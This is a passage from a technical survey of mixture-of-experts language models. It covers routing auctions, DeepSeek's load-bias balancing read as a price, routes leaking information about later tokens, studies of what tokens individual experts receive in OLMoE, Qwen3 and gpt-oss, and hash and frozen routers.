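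1. For each expert, the program subtracts the current token prices from the expert's scores. The results are the tokens' values to that expert.
2. An expert with k places bids on its k most valuable tokens. Each bid equals the token's value minus the value of the expert's next-best token outside those k, plus a tiny increment.
3. Each token goes provisionally to the highest bidder, and its price rises by the winning bid.
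4. In later rounds, an expert that holds a token makes only a minimal bid to keep it, and loses it if another expert bids more.

In the example, ignoring the tiny increments, A first bids on tokens 1 and 2. Its next-best token is token 3, which it values at 3, so it bids 5 − 3 = 2 on token 1 and 4 − 3 = 1 on token 2. B bids 3 on token 1 and 1 on token 4. B wins tokens 1 and 4, A wins token 2, and token 3 has no bidder. The token prices are now 3, 1, 0 and 1. In the second round, token 1 is worth only 2 to A after subtracting its price, while token 3 is still worth 3, so A bids 1 on token 3 and wins it. Every token now has a bidder, so the auction stops. A has tokens 2 and 3, and B has tokens 1 and 4.

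Some batches could take far longer, so the program switches to a greedy rule after 100 rounds, and the resulting assignment may not be optimal. Lewis and colleagues also divided the work among processors, each of which assigns only its own tokens and sends an equal number to every expert. The processors first exchange tokens at random so that the tokens of each text don't have to be split evenly among the experts.

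After the assignment, the layer computes y = h + σ(h·w) E(h), where E is the chosen expert and σ converts its score h·w into a weight between 0 and 1. The auction prices do not appear in this formula. Gradient descent adjusts the chosen expert's score much as in the Switch Transformer.

Lewis and colleagues trained a BASE model and earlier sparse models for about two and a half days each on 128 GPUs. The BASE model reached a lower perplexity than their version of the Switch Transformer and roughly matched a model that sends each token to two experts. It processed 545,000 tokens per second, against 469,000 for Switch. However, the BASE model had one large expert layer in the middle of the network, while the others had an expert layer in every second block, so most of the speed advantage may come from reduced communication. With two BASE layers, the speed fell to 475,000 tokens per second.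 BASE also predicted text better than the two-expert model when both had a single large expert layer, which is stronger evidence for the assignment method itself.

### DeepSeek's load bias

Solving an assignment problem in every layer for every batch takes time. The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted a cheaper method for DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, had introduced this method a few months earlier. They give each expert a load bias bᵢ, which starts at zero and changes once after every batch:

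bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received in the batch, c̄ is the average over all experts, and u is a small step, usually 0.001. The sign is +1 for an underloaded expert and −1 for an overloaded one, so an expert slightly above the average gets the same correction as one far above it. The router selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the ordinary score and bᵢ is the bias, but it weights their outputs by sᵢ alone.

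In the example, A starts with three tokens and B with one. With a step of 0.2, A's bias falls and B's rises by that amount after each batch, reaching −0.6 and +0.6 after three batches. Token 1 now has a biased score of 4.4 for A and 4.6 for B, so it moves to B. With two tokens each, the experts are balanced and the biases stop changing. Token 1's output weight at B is still based on its unbiased score of 4.

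With a step of 2, the biases would never settle. After one batch all four tokens would go to B, and after the next the biases would return to zero and A would again receive three tokens. Wang, Gao and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem in their tests, where a step of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training. A step of 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly at the start.

DeepSeek-V3 kept a balancing loss with a very small weight, although its method is usually called "auxiliary-loss-free". DeepSeek computed this loss separately for each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. The bias cannot do this because it changes only between batches.

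### Where the bias is a price

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) derives the load bias from the assignment problem that BASE solves, extended to k experts per token. It treats the requirement that each expert receive the average load L as a constraint and attaches a multiplier to it. A multiplier measures how much the best total would change if the constraint were slightly relaxed, so economists read it as a price. Here the multiplier is the bias, and a negative bias acts as a positive price. Only differences between biases matter, so the final biases of −0.6 and +0.6 in the example correspond to a price of 1.2 on A and zero on B, which is within the range from 1 to 2.

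The standard way to find such multipliers is to change each one in proportion to the excess load, route again, and repeat. DeepSeek's rule instead changes each one by a fixed amount, and does so only once before moving on to the next batch. The teams that Groves and Radner studied likewise had to act before prices had settled.

Part of the analogy is exact. For any fixed set of biases, the router's choice has the highest total score, before biases are added, among all assignments with the same loads. Each bias adds the same amount to the score of every token its expert receives, so assignments with the same loads gain the same total from the biases and can differ only in their original scores. If every expert receives the same number of tokens, the router has therefore solved the assignment problem.

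Whether the loads become even is harder to prove. Han and Zhong proved that every expert's load ends up within E − 1 tokens of the average and stays there if the scores don't change from batch to batch, no two biased scores tie, and the step is small enough. With the settings in their experiments (64 experts, 6 active per token, and about 262,000 tokens per batch), the bound is 63 tokens from an average of about 24,600, or 0.3 percent.

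However, the condition on the step is very strict. For any two experts, each token has a gap between its two scores, as shown in the last row of the example's table. The step must be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' gaps. In the example that limit is 0.5. In a real batch the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps lie between −1 and 1, and with 262,000 of them, at least two must be within 0.000008 of each other. The step would then have to be below 0.000004, at least 250 times smaller than the one DeepSeek used. The proof gives a reason why the rule tends toward balance, but it does not cover the rule at its usual step size.

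Real scores also change as the model trains. Han and Zhong model this by assuming that each expert's scores are independent random draws from a fixed distribution, and they use a step size proportional to 1/n at the nth batch. The total shortfall compared with the best fixed biases then grows only logarithmically with the number of batches. They call the independence assumption a simplification and show that the distributions were fairly stable in a model with a billion parameters. Independence cannot hold strictly for softmax scores, because each token's scores add up to 1, so a high score for one expert means lower scores for the others.

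### How the bias compares with the balancing loss

Wang, Gao and colleagues measured imbalance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average, averaged over layers. In their billion-parameter model, the excess was 72 percent with a balancing loss and 4 percent with the load bias. Han and Zhong measured the average deviation from an even load and found that the loss balanced better, with a deviation of 0.074 compared with 0.089 for the bias. These results need not conflict, because Han and Zhong gave the balancing loss a weight of 1, a thousand times what Wang, Gao and colleagues used.

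The evidence on prediction quality is also mixed. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) both used the load bias as a baseline for their own methods.

| Study | Total parameters | Measure | Balancing loss | Load bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
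| Wang, Gao and colleagues | 1 billion | Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | 3 billion | Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Han and Zhong | 1 billion | Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| Sun and colleagues | 575 million | Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.892 | 2.898 |
| Teng and colleagues | 10.3 billion | Average score on seven tasks (higher is better) | 0.663 | 0.643 |

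Results can't be compared across rows because the data and models differ. Within rows, the bias was slightly better in the first two studies, about equal in the third and clearly worse in the fourth. It also beat the Switch loss in Omi and colleagues' smaller model. The bias avoids gradients that compete with prediction, but the benefit seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

### Routes that depend on other tokens

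A language model must predict each token from the earlier ones alone. BASE breaks this rule during training. In the example, suppose token 4 is the last word of the sentence and its score for A is 6 instead of 1. The best balanced assignment then gives tokens 2 and 4 to A and moves token 3 to B, so the route of token 3 carries information about the word after it. Lewis and colleagues therefore used the auction only in training and sent each token to its highest-scoring expert when testing the model. The test-time load was less balanced than in models trained with a balancing loss.

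In expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the batch until it is full, and a token can go to any number of experts. In the example, A takes tokens 1 and 2, and B takes tokens 1 and 4. The load is even, but token 1 gets two experts and token 3 gets none. Tokens can receive different amounts of computation, which may be useful if some are harder than others. If token 4 had a score of 4.5 for A, it would displace token 2, so here too a later token can change an earlier token's route.

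Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated how much information such routes could carry. In a model with nine expert layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token, the capacity is about 50 bits per token. Identifying the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. Because the 50 bits are an upper limit on what routes could reveal, they also looked for signs that a model uses this capacity. When experts chose their tokens from blocks of only 512 tokens, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10 percent. Mixing tokens from different texts before the choice reduced the drop, which is the expected result if the model had been getting information about later tokens from the routes.

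In OLMoE, the selection of experts adds no information to the token's own vector h, but in BASE training and expert-choice routing it can, because the selection also depends on the other tokens. The selected expert cannot use this extra information, since it computes only on h. However, its output differs from what another expert would have returned, and later layers can use that difference, so the information is not private to the expert.

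DeepSeek's bias avoids the leak because it depends only on earlier batches. Sun and colleagues removed the leak from expert choice in the same way. For each expert, they keep a running average of the lowest score that would have won a place in recent batches, and a token goes to every expert for which its score exceeds this threshold. In the example, thresholds of 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B reproduce the expert-choice assignment, and no token's route depends on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is again a price, set before the token arrives. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this method gave a validation loss of 2.620, compared with 2.687 for ordinary top-k routing with a balancing loss. However, it balances the load only on average. Early thresholds are also so inaccurate that many experts would receive hardly any tokens, so Sun and colleagues used ordinary expert choice as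 a warm-up for the first 4,000 training steps.

The Sinkhorn algorithm approximates the BASE assignment more quickly. It allows a token to be split between experts, then alternately rescales the shares until each token's shares add up to one and each expert has its exact load. Applied to the example at a temperature of 1, it gives A 41, 84, 66 and 9 percent of the four tokens. Sending each token to the expert with the larger share again yields the best balanced assignment. The rescaling factors act as prices, with a price of about 1.34 on A. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, used this variant because it runs much faster on specialized hardware. In their tests, models using it predicted text better than models using two other routing methods. The shares still depend on the whole batch, so the problem of depending on later tokens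 remains. As Li notes, joint assignment over a batch suits token-by-token generation poorly, and neither BASE nor expert choice replaced top-k routing in text generators.

### Prices without hidden values

Before the auction in a BASE layer begins, the program has already computed every score from the hidden states and the experts' vectors, so the prices on experts reveal no private information. The Hungarian algorithm would find an equally good assignment from the same scores without any bids, but Lewis and colleagues chose the auction for its speed. In an auction for a painting, by contrast, the bids help reveal the bidders' private values. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole markets in 1945, writing that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people that no planner could collect.

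The experts' own networks run only after the auction has ended, so nothing they compute on a token can affect the bid for that token. The prices enter neither the layer's output nor any separate loss for the expert. An expert that wins a high-priced token is therefore no worse off than one that wins a low-priced token. It has no payoff of its own, and the program calculates its bids, so it could not gain by withholding or misreporting a value. The prices in BASE and in DeepSeek-V3 ration places and do not elicit hidden knowledge, though designers could build a different kind of auction in which experts bid costs that only they know.

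BASE does scatter information, but among processors rather than experts. Each processor solves the assignment problem for its own tokens without access to the tokens on other machines, so the combined assignment may be worse than one computed for the whole batch. The processors optimize the same objective with different information, so they resemble a team in the sense of team theory.

A serious objection to this account is that the scores, though open, are only estimates of how useful each expert would be, and they may be wrong. If B would process token 2 better than A, the score of 1 doesn't reflect this, and the auction finds the best assignment for the wrong scores. Balancing helps a little, in the same way as the noise that Chen and colleagues added to the scores. In the example, B processes token 1, so gradient descent can correct B's score for it.

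An expert chosen in this way may also be poorly trained for the token. Teng and colleagues warn of this and propose giving more weight in training to experts with high losses. When they sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the extra loss was 4.3 percent smaller with their method than with standard training. Training can therefore reduce the extra loss, but the test does not measure how often an ordinary router's scores fail to reflect an expert's ability. Such a hidden ability would be closer to a type than anything in the auction is. Experiments that let experts select themselves could test whether an expert's own computations reveal it.

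## OLMoE, gpt-oss and Qwen3: what the tokens sent to one expert have in common

BASE's auction and DeepSeek's load bias control how many tokens each expert receives, but the router's scores mainly determine which ones. The scores could divide text by subject, language, grammar or some pattern that has no name. This division affects what information an expert could hold that the others lack. For example, an expert would have something close to exclusive knowledge of medicine if it had learned from nearly all the medical text in the training data, but not if it had learned from a small share of every subject.

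### Subjects in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, but not in Mixtral

Researchers usually test for specialization by running texts from several sources through a trained model and counting how often the router selects each expert for each source. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report that the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 both found domain specialization, with texts from different domains activating markedly different sets of experts. By contrast, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) quotes Mistral AI's developers as surprised to find no "obvious patterns" in how the router assigned topics to experts in Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, two of them active.

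Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the cause is sparse upcycling, in which developers start all the experts as copies of one trained feed-forward network. Mixtral also has few experts. On average, each processes a quarter of all tokens, compared with an eighth in OLMoE and about 3 percent in DeepSeek-V3. An expert with that large a share can hardly be narrowly specialized.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that counting selections by source also has weaknesses. The researcher picks the categories in advance, usually only a few, although a layer may have more than a hundred experts. Every token in a mathematics file counts as mathematics, including the story in a word problem. A selection also counts in full even though the selected expert can contribute almost nothing to the layer's output.

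### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argued that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, which they merged into nine groups, such as physics, social science, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's weights at the last token in every layer. They averaged the weights within each group and listed the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number the model normally runs per token. They then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

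In OLMoE the average similarity between two groups was 0.87, which means their lists of eight experts had about seven and a half in common. Two lists of eight drawn at random from 64 experts would share one expert on average, for a similarity of about 0.07.

The similarity was also 0.87 in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts plus two shared experts. Shared experts run on every token, regardless of the router. DeepSeek introduced them to hold knowledge that all text requires, so that the routed experts could specialize. By this measure, the routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were no more specialized than those in the other two models.

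A committee is the set of experts that rank in the top k in more than 80 percent of the groups and have the best combinations of high and steady rank. Wang, Xu and colleagues found one to five members per layer, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite four experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight. But membership was sensitive to the number of active experts. When they ran OLMoE with six instead of eight, only 39 percent of the original members remained.

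The main doubt about these results concerns the last token, where the model is about to name a letter whether the multiple-choice question was about contract law or chemical bonds. The hidden states there may be similar because the task is the same. The overlap of 0.87 would then be weak evidence of how the router treats the earlier legal and chemical text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues deny that the question format produced the committees. They repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and again found small groups of dominant experts, but membership depended mostly on the kind of text. In the 14 layers for which they list both results, the MMLU committees have 32 members in all, and only eight of these reappear in the same layer's committee for web text. Chance alone would produce about one, so a few experts may be dominant for any kind of text. The web texts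 differed from MMLU in both format and language, so the comparison cannot separate the two influences.

They also cite the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts receive the same weight and approaches 1 when a few receive everything. A single token that gives equal weight to k of E experts and none to the rest already produces a coefficient of 1 − k/E, so their values are less extreme than they look.

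| Model | Active experts | Gini coefficient for one token with equal weights | Gini coefficient that Wang, Xu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The reported inequality is therefore roughly what we would expect if every question ended with nearly the same token and the router treated it nearly the same way each time. The value is higher for Qwen3 because it runs a smaller fraction of its experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead interpret the higher value as a sign that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominance of a few.

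Measurements over whole texts give a different result. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted the experts selected for every token that a model generated when answering questions from nine datasets, including mathematics, medicine, law and programming. Its isolation score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the expert use in one dataset and in the others, so it is 0 if all datasets use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they have none in common. The scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 for two versions of Qwen3-30B, and from 0.22 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1. Isolation and Jaccard similarity are different measures, and these datasets vary in format as well as subject. Still, the Qwen3 scores make it unlikely that the model uses almost the same experts for everything.

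Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that format matters. They ranked individual neurons inside the experts (the intermediate numbers that an expert computes on the way to its output) by how much they contribute to the layer's output on a given kind of text. Two samples with the same content and format shared 61 to 67 percent of their top neurons. Two samples from the same content category shared only 35 percent when one was multiple-choice and the other was not. A direct test would compare the nine MMLU groups at every token and not only the last, but nobody seems to have run it. Until someone does, 0.87 is best read as the overlap at the last token, where the model answers.

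Part of the committee finding is likely to hold under such a test. Wang, Xu and colleagues noticed that words such as "the", "in" and "Which" went to the same committee members in at least three subject groups, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. Function words make up a large share of any text, so if the router sorts even partly by word, some experts will receive many tokens in every subject.

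### Why similar tokens go to similar experts

A router has no list of subjects or parts of speech. It multiplies the token's vector u by the matrix W, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive most of what experts have in common from this one fact. In its simplest form the argument is that for two tokens with vectors u and u′,

‖Wu − Wu′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖u − u′‖

where ‖u − u′‖ is the distance between the vectors and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. If the vectors are close together, their scores must be too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that measures distance mainly along the directions in which hidden states actually vary, and pairs of tokens from web text in five models behaved as it predicts.

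Tokens with similar router scores need not have similar vectors. OLMoE's router turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so a vector can change along at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting its scores. In the five models, tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar scores and sometimes did not. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but their data only support the claim that it is sufficient. Top-k selection also has a sharp cutoff, so a small change in a vector can change which experts are selected. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the highest-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but more than 40 percent of tokens got a different sixth-ranked expert.

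This explains the domain specialization in the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reports. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts with more similar average hidden states also had more similar expert use. Pairs with one text from each collection tended to have less similar hidden states. On this account, text from different domains goes to different experts because attention and the earlier layers already represent it differently, and the router's choices depend on that representation.

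The balancing loss affects which differences between tokens the router uses. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a component μ, shared by the whole batch, and a component of its own. If μ adds 3 to expert A's score and 1 to expert B's, A has a two-point advantage on every token and is likely to receive too many. The balancing loss pushes the router to make the two amounts equal. Adding the same number to all scores changes neither the softmax nor the top-k selection, so the router then ignores μ and sorts tokens by what distinguishes them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove this for small scores and a simplified balancing loss, without the prediction loss that would pull the router in other directions. The result may help explain why balancing over only a few texts at a time blurs specialization, since all the tokens in a text share its subject. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos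 and colleagues (2026) found that the number of texts over which a model balances matters more than the balancing method.

In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer and four active, the hidden states within a text grow more alike with depth. The router's scores do not, because the router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share, as the proof suggests. In two models trained without such a loss, the router did not suppress the common direction. However, their developers also used a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and in one of the models the hidden states did not grow more alike, so the comparison cannot show that the loss was responsible.

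At a finer scale, the subject of a text is a poor guide to which experts process it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with solutions written by 60 language models, and ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routed work. Solutions to the same problem by two different models had about 60 percent of these experts in common, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. Two solutions to the same problem by one model overlapped far more. Which model wrote a solution therefore influenced the routing about as much as which problem it solved. All the texts were competition mathematics, so routing could still differ greatly between mathematics and law.

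A model can also send unrelated texts to many of the same experts. While gpt-oss-20b was processing its input, its late layers used nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed more once the model began writing its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the late layers were already preparing the formulaic words that begin every gpt-oss answer. They reduced the effect by removing the markers that frame a chat message, and found no comparable effect in ERNIE 4.5, which answers without a separate reasoning phase. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, but it gives another reason to distrust routes recorded just before a model answers.

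### Twenty features in eleven clusters

If routes depend on the hidden state, researchers can ask which parts of it lead to a particular expert. Lasy and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Their list for OLMoE has 32,768 features, and each hidden state uses 32 of them. Many features are active on one recognizable kind of text, so researchers can use the list as a set of categories without having to choose the categories beforehand.

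Lasy and colleagues distinguish two ways experts could specialize. Under domain specialization, the features that route tokens to an expert are related, so anatomy, diseases and surgery would all go to a medical expert. Under superposed specialization, an expert handles several unrelated narrow topics. They expect superposed specialization because topics that seldom appear together can share weights with little interference. They report one expert for C and C++ preprocessor directives as well as spices and herbs, and another for medical conditions and electronic components.

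To test this, they estimated for each expert which 20 features had the greatest effect on whether the router selected it. A language model described each feature from examples, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert served a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy

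50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The observed averages were 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert's features are thus more closely related than a random selection, but they cover only about a third of the distance from chance to a single cluster.

Both reference points are open to question. A broad field such as medicine could easily take up several of the 50 clusters, so an expert that specializes in medicine might score well above 1. If the clusters are unequal in size, random features would often land in the same large cluster. This would lower the value expected by chance and could explain part of the apparent relatedness. Still, the numbers rule out the possibility that the typical expert serves one topic as narrow as a single cluster.

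Even when an expert's specializations are superposed, a written description can partly predict which tokens are routed to it. Lasy and colleagues had one language model combine an expert's features into a description, and another use that description to predict whether the expert would run on highlighted tokens in new text. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if the predictions include most of the expert's tokens and few others. The average was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting that the expert runs would score 0.26.

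### Closing brackets and Iranian counties

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that most experts perform a narrow task, and that experts are neither specialists in broad fields nor simple processors of particular tokens. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. Another, near the input, completes chemical names that end in "-amine" or "-ium". An expert in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

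The bracket expert shows why it helps to separate routing specialization from functional specialization. It might receive tokens from formulas in physics, economics or any other subject, so the tokens could look mixed even though it nearly always does the same thing with them. To measure both kinds in OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues grouped the model's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of related words. For routing specialization, they compared the clusters of the tokens an expert receives with the average for its layer. For functional specialization, they did the same with the words that the expert's output makes more likely as the next token.

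Routing specialization appeared in the early layers and again, more strongly, in the middle ones. Functional specialization rose sharply in the late layers and was far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that late experts perform precise operations rather than represent broad fields. Part of the gap between 5,000 and 10 clusters comes from the measure itself, because dividing a cluster into smaller ones can reveal differences between experts but cannot remove any. The gap's sharp widening in the late layers is better evidence, since the effect of dividing clusters is present at every depth. The method is also unreliable in early layers, where an expert's output is still far from a prediction of the next word.

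Herbst and colleagues labeled each expert by showing a language model the 20 texts on which the expert changed the running hidden state the most. Another model then used the label to tell apart ten texts on which the expert was active and ten from other experts, and its F1 exceeded 0.8 for most experts. They also used the labels to write new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. For an expert that completes set phrases, the test might be whether it raises the probability of "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it was idle 80 percent of the time. That is weak evidence for the labels, because an OLMoE expert with an average load is idle on 87.5 percent of all tokens.

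These tidy labels seem to contradict the expert that handles both spices and preprocessor directives, but much of the conflict comes from how the test texts were chosen. Herbst and colleagues described each expert by the texts on which it had its strongest effect and tested the description on similar texts. Lasy and colleagues drew their test texts from everything the router sent to the expert. When they tested Herbst and colleagues' method on such texts, it scored only 0.31 in OLMoE, and for 19 percent of the experts the description was so narrow that it scored zero. The scoring rules differed too. With ten positive and ten negative texts, always answering "active" yields an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.8 is closer to guesswork than it appears. The LaTeX label can correctly describe where an expert has its strongest effect and still leave out most of the tokens it processes.

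Zhuo and colleagues avoided this selection of extremes by tracing features back to the experts that produce them. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum of the eight active experts' outputs, so the strength of a feature can be divided exactly among the eight. They call an expert dominant for a feature if it typically supplies at least a fifth of it. Between 57 and 62 percent of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and between 85 and 93 percent had one or two. The router's weights were much more even than the experts' contributions. In the middle layer, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 percent of it on average, while the largest router weight was 23 percent.

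By reading the features, Zhuo and colleagues found one expert mainly for Java and Android, another for the visible part of web pages, and separate experts for geometry and for arithmetic with polynomials. The categories "code" and "mathematics" would have hidden this division. However, the researchers summarized each expert by the most frequent words in its feature descriptions, which emphasizes the main themes and plays down unusual features. Their finding that a few themes dominate most experts is therefore compatible with the unrelated extra topics that Lasy and colleagues describe.

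### Words, contexts, subjects and neurons

Several of the disagreements arise because researchers looked at different layers, and context affects routing more in deeper layers. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a passage of code. Most of the selected experts were the same in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Researchers who look only at early layers will therefore conclude that routing follows words. An earlier analysis of OpenMoE had found that an expert's specialty did not depend on context, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training. In the last layers, the hidden state increasingly reflects what the model is about to write, and the narrow operations described by Herbst and colleagues become more prominent.

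The result depends just as much on whether experts or neurons are compared. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues show how an expert can receive tokens from many subjects and still favour some of them. In six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they took the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each kind of text, such as chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance. So the computation differs between subjects more than the choice of experts would suggest.

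Most experts contained important neurons for several subjects, but not in equal numbers. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues looked at neurons that were in the top set for only one kind of text. In OLMoE, 72 percent of such neurons for a typical kind of text were in about a sixth of the experts. Those experts received a share of the routed tokens 13.5 percentage points larger on that kind of text than on others. The difference was 26 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and less than 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. Someone counting how often each expert is selected would therefore find domain specialization in some models and almost miss it in others, although the neurons specialize by subject in all six models.

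Anyone with a token's vector and the matrix W can compute exactly which experts the router will choose. The router sends each token to the eight experts with the highest scores, and the boundaries between the resulting regions are planes in a space of 2,048 dimensions. These regions follow the model's representation of text, so they match human subjects only where that representation does. This happens for very broad contrasts, such as web text versus mathematics, and for some very narrow topics, such as Iranian counties.

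Almost no expert is therefore the only one to have learned from a whole subject. Text from any field reaches many experts, and each of them also learns from unrelated text. The private information an expert can have is generally narrower and less tidy than a subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about half of the features that an average expert dominates have no other dominant expert, so that expert's weights may hold a skill that the rest of the layer lacks. Such a skill would be a type only in the limited sense that applies to OLMoE's experts, with no accompanying strategy.

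## Frozen routers and removed experts: whether the division of tokens matters

Experts in OLMoE, gpt-oss and Qwen3 receive recognizably different tokens, but that does not show that the models depend on the difference. Another division might work equally well, and the remaining experts might compensate if one were removed. Researchers test the first possibility by replacing or freezing the router, and the second by removing experts.

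### Hash routing

Hash routing replaces the learned router with a fixed table, written before training, that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* as a simpler alternative to the Switch Transformer and BASE. The expert still computes on the full hidden state, but context does not affect which expert runs, so the word "bank" goes to the same expert in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

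In their main experiments, Roller and colleagues trained on Reddit discussions with a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens. One layer had 64 experts, so an average expert handled about 125 vocabulary entries. They tried several tables:

| Model | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense model with the same computation | 24.90 |
| Switch Transformer | 23.65 |
| Hash: random table | 23.22 |
| Hash: table that evens out the load | 23.16 |
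| Hash: similar tokens to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Hash: similar tokens spread over the experts | 23.17 |
| Hash: by position in the text | 25.07 |

A random table beat a trained router. The balanced table's lead grew from 0.49 to 0.63 with 128 experts, but with five expert layers of 16 experts each, the Switch Transformer did better, at 23.00 against 23.21 (lower is better). Roller and colleagues suspect that learning to route matters more when there are few experts to choose from.

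One proposed explanation for why a fixed table works is that a learned router keeps changing which tokens an expert receives while the expert is still learning to process them. Grouping similar tokens in the same expert made performance worse, perhaps because that expert then has to do all the work of telling near-synonyms apart, which takes a lot of capacity.

A table that assigns tokens to experts by position is as fixed as the others, but the model using it did slightly worse than one with no experts. Any word can appear at any position, so every expert received a sample of everything. A fixed assignment, even an arbitrary one, is useful when it keeps sending the same token to the same expert, because each expert can then learn about particular tokens.

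### Frozen and constantly changing routers

Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, tested whether the division of tokens matters by training small GPT-2-type models with four experts per layer, two of them active. One version had ordinary learned routers. Another kept the routers' random starting weights throughout training, and a third used new random router weights at every training step.

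| Training data | Learned | Frozen | Re-randomized | Dense, same active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in four languages | 9.907 | 9.810 | 11.752 | 10.831 |
| English web text | 22.632 | 22.687 | 26.879 | 24.387 |

The frozen routers matched the learned ones to within 0.1 in perplexity, a gap too small to interpret because Fan and colleagues could run each model only once. The re-randomized routers did far worse. On the Wikipedia data they were barely better than a dense model with a single ordinary feed-forward network, which reached a perplexity of 11.815. One would expect this if the four experts had become near copies of one another, since each learned from the same mixture of tokens over many steps.

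The re-randomized router sent similar tokens to similar experts within any one step, as any linear router does. The random hash table did not group tokens by similarity, but its assignments stayed the same from step to step. Since the table worked and the re-randomized router failed, lasting assignments seem to matter more than grouping by similarity.

Fan and colleagues also tried a division that a person might choose, sending each of the four languages to a different expert. This gave a perplexity of 11.716, compared with 11.605 for a learned router that also chose one expert per text and used it in every layer. They suggest that related languages may benefit from learning concepts together, which separate experts prevent.

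### How earlier layers adapt to a frozen router

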